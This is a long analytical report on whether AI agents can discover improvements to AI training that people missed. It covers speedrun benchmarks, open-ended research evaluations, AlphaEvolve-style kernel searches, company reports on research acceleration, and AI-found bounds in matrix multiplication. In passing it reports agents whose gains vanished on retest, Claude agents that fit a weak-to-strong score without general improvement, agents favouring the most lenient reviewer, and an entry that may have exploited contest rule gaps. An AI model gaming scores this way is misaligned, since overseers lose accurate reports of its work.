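NanoGPT-Bench, a test from the company Intology, is also based on the speedrun but gives a much lower result. Agents recovered only 9.3 percent of about five months of human progress. They had 2.7 days on eight chips, according to Prime Intellect, less than a third of the time that Fable 5's best run took. The two percentages also refer to different amounts of human progress, so the ninefold gap between them is not a direct measure of how much the agents differed in ability.

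METR (2026) tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI agents and humans using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human below that budget and worse value above it.

1. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent improvement to the speedrun. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.
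2. It then let six agents work from the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and tracked how much they improved it as they spent money on chips and on running the model.
3. The agents' horizons came out between zero and $3,000.

At $2,500 per percentage point, a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of only 1.2 percent. Beyond $3,000, the agents' progress slowed so much that a person would have been cheaper. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real gains. Their scores rose during the runs, but the improvement vanished when METR retested the final recipes.

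GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. METR still concluded that agents working alone had no dramatic effect on progress in the speedrun, though agents working with people might. The price of the human work is uncertain because it rests mostly on two people's recollections. A higher price would lengthen the horizons, but the curves flatten so quickly that the total improvement would not change much.

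The starting point also explains part of the difference from Fable 5's result. METR's agents began at record number 78, after people had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies. Prime Intellect's agents began from a recipe that people had already beaten by 690 steps, so there was certainly a lot left to find. A search for an insight that everybody has missed is more like METR's setup.

### Methods that have to work more than once

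A trick that speeds up one small model on one dataset may be useless elsewhere. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test for methods that generalize. It has 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent may change a single component, such as the optimizer or a part of the architecture, and the new version has to work in at least three settings.

The scoring penalizes methods that work well in only some settings. On each measure within a setting, the worst of several human methods gets 0 and the best gets 50. The task score is the geometric mean of the settings' scores, which for three settings is the cube root of their product. A method that scores 80, 80 and 10 therefore gets 40, although its ordinary average is 57.

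No single human method is best in every setting, so the best ones average 42.6 instead of 50. The agents could see the code for these methods and could test their own methods up to three times before submitting.

| Area | Best human method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
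| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 28.2 | 34.4 |
| Average of all 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |

The agents fell short of the best human methods overall, but Opus 4.6 beat them by nearly nine points in the area that includes optimizers. This is potentially more interesting than a rediscovery, because an agent that beats the best known method has found something that the inventors of those methods had not. However, the area has only 13 tasks, and the comparison covers only human methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce.

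Experts who examined the submissions found them not very original. The agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Really new components were rare and usually came without a reason to expect them to help. Several of the weaker models also did better when asked to tune an existing method than when asked to invent one.

More searching did not fix this. Lyu and colleagues tried many independent attempts, longer runs, and an evolutionary search that kept and modified the best candidates. Scores on the easier tasks rose and then leveled off, and scores on a harder task stayed below that of the best human method. When the agents could see only two of the three settings, the evolutionary search maintained or improved the scores on those two, but the score on the hidden setting got worse.

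This is a problem for the idea that a huge AI workforce would make up for weak individual researchers. If additional agents mostly repeat each other, the new research effort (*M* in the skeptics' formula) grows much more slowly than the number of agents. But the models in the full study are from early 2026, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 on Prime Intellect's test suggests that such results go out of date within months.

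### Choosing what to work on

To find a decisive insight, someone would probably have to notice a promising question, decide how much effort it deserved, and recognize the answer, all without being given a scored task. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of open-ended work in July 2026 with two "shadow evaluations", described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology). An agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and writes its own paper about it. The original authors then review the result.

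The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, chips and $3,000 to spend on the model. Both papers failed, scoring 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents could read the literature, set up the software and run hundreds of experiments. They were bad at deciding which hypothesis deserved a large share of the budget and at noticing when an approach had failed.

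Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, so lack of money was not the reason. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline. Automatic reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them. When the automatic reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's different answer too harshly. But the agents' own reviewing tools produced similar assessments, so unfairness alone is unlikely to explain the human reviewers' verdict.

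Lyu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a more controlled test. In five tasks on training language models, they let agents decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute among small and large experiments, instead of giving them two full-size practice runs. This freedom generally made the results worse, and only one of the five models, GPT-5.4, improved. Human researchers regularly make this kind of choice because they don't have enough compute to test every idea at full scale.

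By contrast, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did well on TasteVal, an autumn 2026 test that compared 20 models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments. It matched the human reference with 2.3 times less experimental compute. This is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who expect AI to find hidden insights, because chips for experiments are the main limit on a large AI workforce.

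If the saving carried over to research in general, making experiments 2.3 times as productive, the two million AI researchers in the earlier calculation would do the work of 230,000 rather than 100,000. Their chance of finding a decisive insight in the first year would rise from 9 percent to 19 percent. Assuming that the saving would carry over is generous, because hidden insights may depend on thinking of an experiment that nobody has considered, which is harder than choosing well among possible experiments.

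Newer models may not have overcome the weakness in research judgment seen in models from early and mid-2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work in November, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. These tasks did not involve inventing training methods, but settling for a first attempt would hinder any search for something that others have overlooked.

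### Small budgets and remembered answers

Nearly all these tests have two problems, which bias the results in opposite directions. Small budgets make agents look worse than they might be in a company with a large data center. The costs in the table leave out the cost of running the agent, which makes agents look cheaper than they are. These costs assume $2.50 per chip-hour.

| Test | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
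|---|---|---|
| MLS-Bench, average task | 5 | $13 |
| NanoGPT-Bench | 520 | $1,300 |
| Optimizer speedrun, Fable 5's longest run | up to 1,700 | $4,200 |
| SDPO rediscovery test | 3,000 | $7,500 |

The OpenRSI project plans tests closer to the scale of real model development. Its sample tasks need between 5,815 and 20,864 chip-hours per run, which costs up to about $52,000. Even these runs are tiny by industry standards. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the entire computing budget of the SDPO test is about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, is over 20,000 times as large.

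Like the $8 tests of neglected ideas, these tests are therefore fairly informative about ideas that help at every scale, but not about ideas that help only in the largest runs.

A model that read about a method during training can produce it on request, which may look like a discovery and make the model seem more capable than it is. Epoch AI could rule this out for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 because the SDPO paper was too recent to be in their training data. But the test had stopped working for the next models before the results were published.

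The problem is more complicated for speedruns. METR notes that a starting record should be neither too old, because the agent may have read about later improvements, nor too new, because other agents may already have made the improvements that agents find easiest. Developers might also train their models on the speedrun itself, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does.

A model without internet access can still use what it has already learned. Prime Intellect found that removing access made the agents slightly more creative, since they no longer concentrated on other people's entries, but they still built their recipes from ideas that resemble published ones. Fable 5's 82 percent therefore probably overstates its ability to invent. Remembered answers affect the 15 percent and 2 percent scores in the SDPO test much less. The small budget is the bigger concern there, so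 those scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Finding what people found and finding what people missed

Even a perfect rediscovery test would measure only whether AI can find what people have already found. An AI might fail to rediscover SDPO and still be good at finding ideas that people are bad at noticing. Or it might rediscover everything in the literature because it approaches problems the way researchers do, and therefore miss the same ideas they miss.

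The previous section's method of estimating fish populations makes the second possibility more precise. Suppose people have found 20 improvements to a training recipe, and agents working separately find 16.

- If 15 of the agents' improvements are also on the human list, the estimated total is 20 × 16/15, or about 21. People and agents have found 21 between them, so almost nothing is left for either to discover.
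- If only 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 16/4, or 80. They have found 32 between them, and about 48 remain.

A high rediscovery score is thus good evidence that agents are capable, but also some evidence that they won't find much that people have missed. In Prime Intellect's tests, 18 models mostly found the same ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. This overlap suggests that few ideas remain to be found, but it arose partly because the models learned from human papers, so more may remain than the calculation suggests. It also means that the agents weren't searching where people hadn't looked.

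Tests that start from the best human result show more clearly what people missed. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked on the optimizer contest for about two weeks in May with access to the human records. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, an improvement of 60 over the human baseline that people had missed. In the public contest for the shortest training time, four records are also credited to an AI agent and a human partner, although METR (2026) considers these contributions relatively shallow.

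Later results in the optimizer contest give more evidence of how much the agents had missed. By August, the best human claim was 2,600 steps, 330 fewer than the agent's record, though the claim was still awaiting approval and people may well have had help from AI. Agents had made 10,000 attempts at the same problem, yet less than three and a half months later, others had found further improvements more than five times as large as the agents' own.

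## AI-made improvements to AI software in public records and laboratory reports

The tests above last a few days or weeks and have small budgets. Companies and hobbyists have also used AI to improve AI software outside such tests, in some cases with far more chips, leaving a record of what AI found that people had missed. Most of these finds are useful, but nearly all are small.

### Faster code for the same calculations

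Many of the clearest cases involve kernels, the short programs that each run one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A faster kernel gives the same answer in less time, so a computer can score each attempt by timing it.

The best-known example comes from AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and improves programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how it works:

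1. A program picks earlier solutions from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more capable, propose new versions of the code.
3. Automatic tests run each version and score it.
4. The new versions go into the database, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which ones to build on next.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel that performs it became 23 percent faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1 percent, which illustrates the skeptics' bottleneck argument. A 23 percent speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19 percent. For that to shorten training by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only that much. At the sixfold annual rate of software progress used earlier,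 a 1 percent saving equals about two days of progress.

The idea was not very deep either, since AlphaEvolve found better settings for a technique that people had invented. Engineers already knew that good tiling, which means dividing up the multiplication well, makes a big difference, but the best way to do it depends on the chip. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and worked only from measured running times.

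Meta's system for writing kernels has had similar results. In one test, its kernels ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before in most settings. *KernelEvolve* (2025) grants that human experts might have thought of combining the same operations, but finding the exact dimensions would have taken them a lot of trial and error. The system reduced weeks of development to hours. In cases like this, people had lacked the time to work out the details and had not really missed the idea.

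Another of AlphaEvolve's improvements better fits the idea of a neglected area. AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, a widely used program for the attention calculation in transformers, up to 32.5 percent faster by changing low-level chip instructions. Engineers rarely edit these instructions because the compiler, which translates code into them, has usually optimized them already. AlphaEvolve also found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

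TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps training a language model on the single problem it is trying to solve, so that the model learns from its own attempts. It beat the best known result on all five optimization problems its developers tried, including the design of faster kernels. METR describes the cost of running it as trivial.

The savings can be larger when a company runs finished models for its users. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. "Helping" could mean anything from supplying the main idea to doing routine coding. A 20 percent saving also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but only a quarter more.

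### Changes to how models learn

A decisive insight is more likely to be a new way for models to learn than a faster version of an existing calculation. AI has also made some progress in finding new ways for models to learn.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It lets a coding agent edit the training code of a small language model, train the model briefly, and keep the edit if the result improves. The agent tried about 700 changes to nanochat, a project that Karpathy had already tuned by hand, and kept about 20. Together they cut training time by 11 percent, or about 0.6 percent per change. If the same saving held in the largest training runs, it would be worth a little over three weeks of ordinary software progress. The agent found improvements that an expert had overlooked, but most were better settings or corrections of small mistakes.

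ASI-Arch, from 2025, searched for new architectures. Its developers ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of designs in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. They reported 106 designs that beat the best existing ones. The search took 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 11 per experiment, so the models were small. Finding so many better designs in one search also suggests that the existing ones were fairly easy to beat at that size. Most of the new designs relied on familiar components.

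Its successor, ASI-Evolve (2026), also searched for better training data and reinforcement-learning methods. Its best architecture scored about one percentage point higher on average than DeltaNet, an established human design. If the developers of large models adopted the architecture, as they adopted Muon within about a year, that would be much stronger evidence of a real insight than a gain of this size.

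DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2025 (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), is probably the deepest of these discoveries. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself by a rule that a person normally writes. In DiscoRL, the rule is a neural network that started out random. Many agents used it to learn to play games. A program calculated from their results which small change to the rule would have helped them learn better, made the change, and repeated the process.

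The rule developed on 57 Atari games matched or beat the best human-written rules on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used to develop it. It also led agents to make predictions that nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming. People had worked on such rules for decades, so the result is good evidence that a long human search can leave room for improvement.

But people had designed the space in which the program searched. In a *Nature* commentary, the AI researcher Joel Lehman (2025) considers that design the main conceptual advance. He argues that the space effectively ruled out any very different conception of reinforcement learning, because including one would have taken new human insight. He also thinks the method is unlikely to produce boundless innovation, because it followed a single line of small improvements. His objection about the search space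 applies less well to language models that write code, since they can change any part of a program. Lehman sees them as an obvious alternative.

The most dramatic gain came from a less important discovery. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the parameters of a small language model without training it, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. However, the edit only unlocked an ability the small model already had. Frontier companies work hard to bring out their models' abilities, so they probably have much less left to unlock, and the same idea would probably do little for the best models.

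AI's biggest improvement over human researchers' results was on a safety problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers to simulate people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They score the training by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in a week using existing methods, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in about 800 combined hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

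When Anthropic tried the method on one of its production models, it brought no statistically significant improvement. The agents had an exact score to aim for, and they seem to have found something that suited the test much better than the general problem. If the method had worked as well everywhere, it would be one of the best examples of an AI finding a large idea about AI that people had missed.

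### Human and AI ideas in the same contest

The public speedrun, a contest for the shortest training time, allows a rough comparison that individual successes don't, between AI and people working on the same problem. In April 2026, METR classified all 77 records in the contest by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Together the records made training 31 times as fast.

Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library sped up training by a factor of 6.7. Ideas they adapted from existing work contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed a factor of only 1.6, or about 14 percent of the total speedup on a log scale. Someone who knew the literature and adapted it well, but never had an original idea, could in principle have made training 20 times as fast (6.7 × 3.0), and AI is already good at this kind of work.

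Invention became more common as fewer ready-made ideas remained. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the rest. But Muon alone gave a 1.26-fold speedup, while about 19 later inventions together gave 1.27-fold, or roughly 1.3 percent each.

In the four records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, the agents mostly made the code run more efficiently or adjusted the training schedule. Small companies had built these agents specifically for such work. None of the four ideas was an invention. The most interesting find came from an agent called Station, which noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

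Four records are too few to show that AI is less inventive than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, the chance that four picked at random would include none is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. METR therefore finds that the AI entries are not very different from a random sample of recent human ones. Nobody disclosed how many failed attempts came before the AI entries or how much a person guided each agent.

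### Has the overall rate of discovery changed?

If AI were finding many things that people had missed, the total rate of discovery should have risen, whoever gets the credit. In August 2026, METR looked for such increases in as many fields as it could find data for. It treated January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might begin to show. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

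Disclosures of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into programs, accelerated the most. The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts a large part of internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 through August 5, an annual rate about 11 times as high. AI found at least 18 of the 39, in public code that security experts had examined for many years.

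This seems to be the best evidence in METR's data against the idea that a long search by capable people leaves little to find. However, it shows that people miss many small things rather than one large thing. In cURL, a program for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws with an AI credit were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to use has also grown much more slowly than the number of known flaws.

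METR found some acceleration in mathematics, though it is harder to measure. METR found no clear change in any of seven series in optimization, the field closest to AI software.

| Series | Record up to August 2026 | Credited AI contribution |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular progress since September 2025 | Five entries, with a fairly small share of the total gain |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training a small image classifier) | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23 percent | That record |
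| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed copy of Wikipedia text) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (commercial optimization software) | Gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB (a library of optimization problems) | Most progress in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish (a chess program) | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6 percent speed increase |
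| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Fell by 0.0024 in six steps after 2010 | None |

Hiverge, a company that also has an entry in the nanoGPT speedrun, set the CIFAR-10 record by cutting training time from 2.59 seconds to about 2. That improvement was not unusually large by the contest's history. A later claim of 1.828 seconds involves Claude Fable, but the contest has not accepted it, and METR notes that the entry may have exploited gaps in the rules.

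METR finds the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling because systems such as TTT-Discover can improve on the best known answers so cheaply. Its possible explanations are that AI is worse at optimization than at finding security flaws, that companies are keeping their improvements secret, or that the data are too poor to show a change.

METR also suggests that people have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities. This is plausible, since Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in AI credits to find and fix them, and nobody seems to have paid for a comparable search for a better chess program.

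A moderate acceleration would also be hard to detect in this series. Gurobi's four annual gains average 8.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. If AI doubled the pace in 2026, that year's gain would be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which could easily be chance. The data are decent evidence that AI had not transformed public work on optimization by August, but they cannot rule out a substantial contribution.

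In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered one of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, from about 2.371 to 2.25. That drop is roughly 50 times the total improvement between 2010 and 2024, and nothing in the earlier trend suggested it. The exponent describes how the amount of computation grows as matrices become extremely large, so the result may not make AI training faster. But it shows that a flat trend is weak evidence against a sudden discovery in the near future.

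### What the companies measure

Public records leave out the work of the companies with the most chips and the best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all released some evidence about how much AI speeds up their own research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. Some of the rise may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they hand over.

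Finishing a task is also very different from finding an insight. Someone monitoring a training run needs to notice problems but doesn't need a new idea about how to train. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

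OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who led the first stage of training credited every core idea to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

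Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, and they may not remember exactly where an idea came from. Still, a shift within about two months at a frontier company is notable. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

The effect on OpenAI's overall progress seems much smaller than the growth in its use of agents. By October, each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is 17 percent higher than Epoch AI's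 own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although much of the growth in agent use is probably too recent to have affected the index.

Anthropic's acceleration looks much larger. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The estimate mentioned earlier, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, is based on benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. That partly answers the critics who pointed to spending on compute, though more chips for experiments could still have helped.

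METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration today. But Anthropic told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, not by making contributions on its own, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Such assistance could lead people to an insight sooner, but it is not evidence that the AI had the insight.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if this estimate is accurate, bottlenecks could make the overall speedup much smaller. For example, if AI makes 52 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole gets done 1/(0.48 + 0.52/12), or 1.9, times as fast. Self-reported productivity is often too high, so the true share could be larger and the true speedup smaller.

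In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for new ideas becoming harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

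### What the companies keep secret

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

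This is good evidence that Anthropic knows useful things that its competitors do not, but we can infer little from it about whether AI found those things or whether they include one large insight. McCandlish also wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

A rough calculation shows how large a single hidden insight could be. Progress at 1.9 times the usual rate adds 0.9 years of progress in a year. By the central figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, software provides a bit over half of ordinary progress, so adding those 0.9 years through software alone would take about 1.65 extra years of usual software improvement. Since software usually improves sixfold a year, that is a gain of about 19-fold.

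One insight as large as OpenAI's move to reinforcement learning on checkable answers could explain all of it, or a few dozen improvements of 10 percent each could. METR's description of AI speeding up many kinds of research work fits the second possibility better, but outsiders cannot check.

Secrecy also makes public measures lag behind actual progress. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that a public risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

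Companies may be limiting what outsiders can discover with their models. METR's August study quotes Anthropic as saying it had made Claude Fable 5 less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build systems for the first stage of training. At first, users got no notice when this happened. These limits might have lowered Fable 5's performance in some public experiments, including the rediscovery test in which it made almost no progress, but it still did very well in the optimizer contest.

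Unreported failures create the opposite bias. If 50 teams each set an agent to work on a different problem and only the five that succeed publish, readers see five successes out of five when the true success rate is 10 percent. Autoresearch is unusual because Karpathy reported how many changes the agent tried as well as how many it kept.

One confirmed success is enough to show that AI can find something people missed, even if many failures go unreported. Those failures matter much more for estimating how much a search would cost. Ideas large enough to be decisive are also presumably much rarer than the ones in these records.

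## AI solutions to mathematical and algorithmic problems that people had left open

Most improvements that AI has made to AI software have been gains of a few percent. AI has made much larger discoveries in mathematics and theoretical computer science, often on questions that specialists had studied for decades. These discoveries are the strongest evidence that AI can find things people have missed after a long search, though it is less clear how far this success carries over to AI research. The discoveries closest to AI research involve calculations that computers do all the time.

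### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large ones. To multiply two n-by-n grids, the textbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. A computer can split a larger grid into four blocks, keep splitting each block the same way, and use Strassen's method at every level, so the total grows only as n^2.807. For two 1,024-by-1,024 grids, this takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

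The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest achievable power of n in the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers hoped it was exactly 2, as Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes. By 2026, researchers had proved that it was at most 2.371177. In Quanta's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 small and extremely difficult to obtain.

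In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model lowered the limit to 9/4, or 2.25. The argument takes 13 pages, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), and shows that fast methods exist without constructing one. Four weeks later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit method. It starts with polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². The aim is to multiply one polynomial A by many others (P₁, P₂ and so on) using fewer multiplications than there are products.

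1. Form the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, *c* of them in all.
2. Multiply each difference by A, which takes *c* multiplications.
3. Shift the results by 0, 1, 2 and more powers of z, and add them up. Everything in the middle cancels, leaving AP₁ minus a shifted copy of the last product.
4. If *c* is large enough, these two terms don't overlap, so the computer can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one by one.
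5. A gap remains between the two terms. Mix one more polynomial into the inputs so that part of its product with A lands in the gap.

The first four steps get *c* + 1 products out of *c* multiplications, but they make each input slightly longer, which uses up the saving. The extra product in the gap brings the net gain. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and converts it into a recipe for blocks of a matrix, like Strassen's. The exponent can then get as close as one likes to

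(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, which already beats the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and as *c* grows it approaches 2.25.

None of these steps required a modern computer, and the techniques that Pass cites for them are decades old. People seem to have overlooked a fairly short idea for a very long time, even though a few of them were looking hard and knew exactly what they wanted. They had no trouble understanding it once it was found. Within six weeks, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, had both extended the proof to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The first paper also showed that no combination of the same ingredients could give a bound below 9/4.

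On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 2.25. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that a lower exponent would let engineers build a circuit that checks a list for repeated items with fewer parts than the proof shows to be necessary. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2. OpenAI's result contradicts an argument the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun published in September that the exponent is exactly 2. The proof checker Lean, which verifies every logical step by computer, has accepted OpenAI's exponent.

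Large language models use grids with roughly 10,000 rows. The table ignores hidden constants, fixed factors that multiply the whole count but don't appear in the exponents.

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3.1 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
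| The value many had hoped for | 2 | 100 million |

A hidden constant of 1,000 would cancel the new method's thousandfold saving over the textbook method at this size, and the new method beats Strassen's only if the constant is below 170. With a constant of a million, it would need a thousand times as many operations as the textbook method. It would not catch up until n reached 100 million, when a single matrix would fill about 20 petabytes.

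Pass calls the real constants "enormous". The earlier record methods had the same problem because, according to *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024), their basic blocks had more entries than the visible universe has atoms. Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody has found a case in which the 9/4 method is faster in practice. So by the measure theorists use, AI found a very large improvement to the main calculation in AI training, but it has not yet made training cheaper.

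### The Fourier transform and other supposed speed limits

The discrete Fourier transform takes a list of n samples, such as points in a sound recording, and calculates the strength of each frequency. Every output depends on every sample, so the direct calculation takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, reuses intermediate sums and needs only about n log n operations, where log n is the number of times you halve n to reach 1, or about 13.3 for a list of 10,000.

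Many researchers thought that computing the discrete Fourier transform required on the order of n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that beat this by a tiny margin. Other people then improved the method, and *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.997. In November OpenAI went much further, with a method that gets as close as one likes to n times the square root of log n and a proof that no method of the standard type can do better.

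That proof concerns circuits that only add numbers after multiplying them by fixed weights. A circuit with too few additions could only produce a table of weights that splits into two simple parts, one in which few inputs connect directly to outputs and another made of corrections built from a small number of sums. Kasanmascheff explains that the proof shows the Fourier transform's table doesn't split this way. Lean has checked both the faster method and the limit.

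| Method | Growth | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 100 million |
| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 132,900 |
| October 2026, refined | n (log n)^0.997 | 131,800 |
| November 2026 | close to n √(log n) | 36,500 |

The October method saves 0.8 percent at this size, so a constant 1 percent larger than the usual one would wipe out the gain. With a constant twice the usual one, it would not break even until n had more than 10⁹⁹ digits. The November method is closer to being useful, since it would be faster at n = 10,000 with a constant up to 3.6 times the usual one. With a constant ten times the usual one, n would have to reach about 10³⁰, far more samples than any computer can store. Neither method currently looks useful, and most language models don't rely on Fourier transforms.

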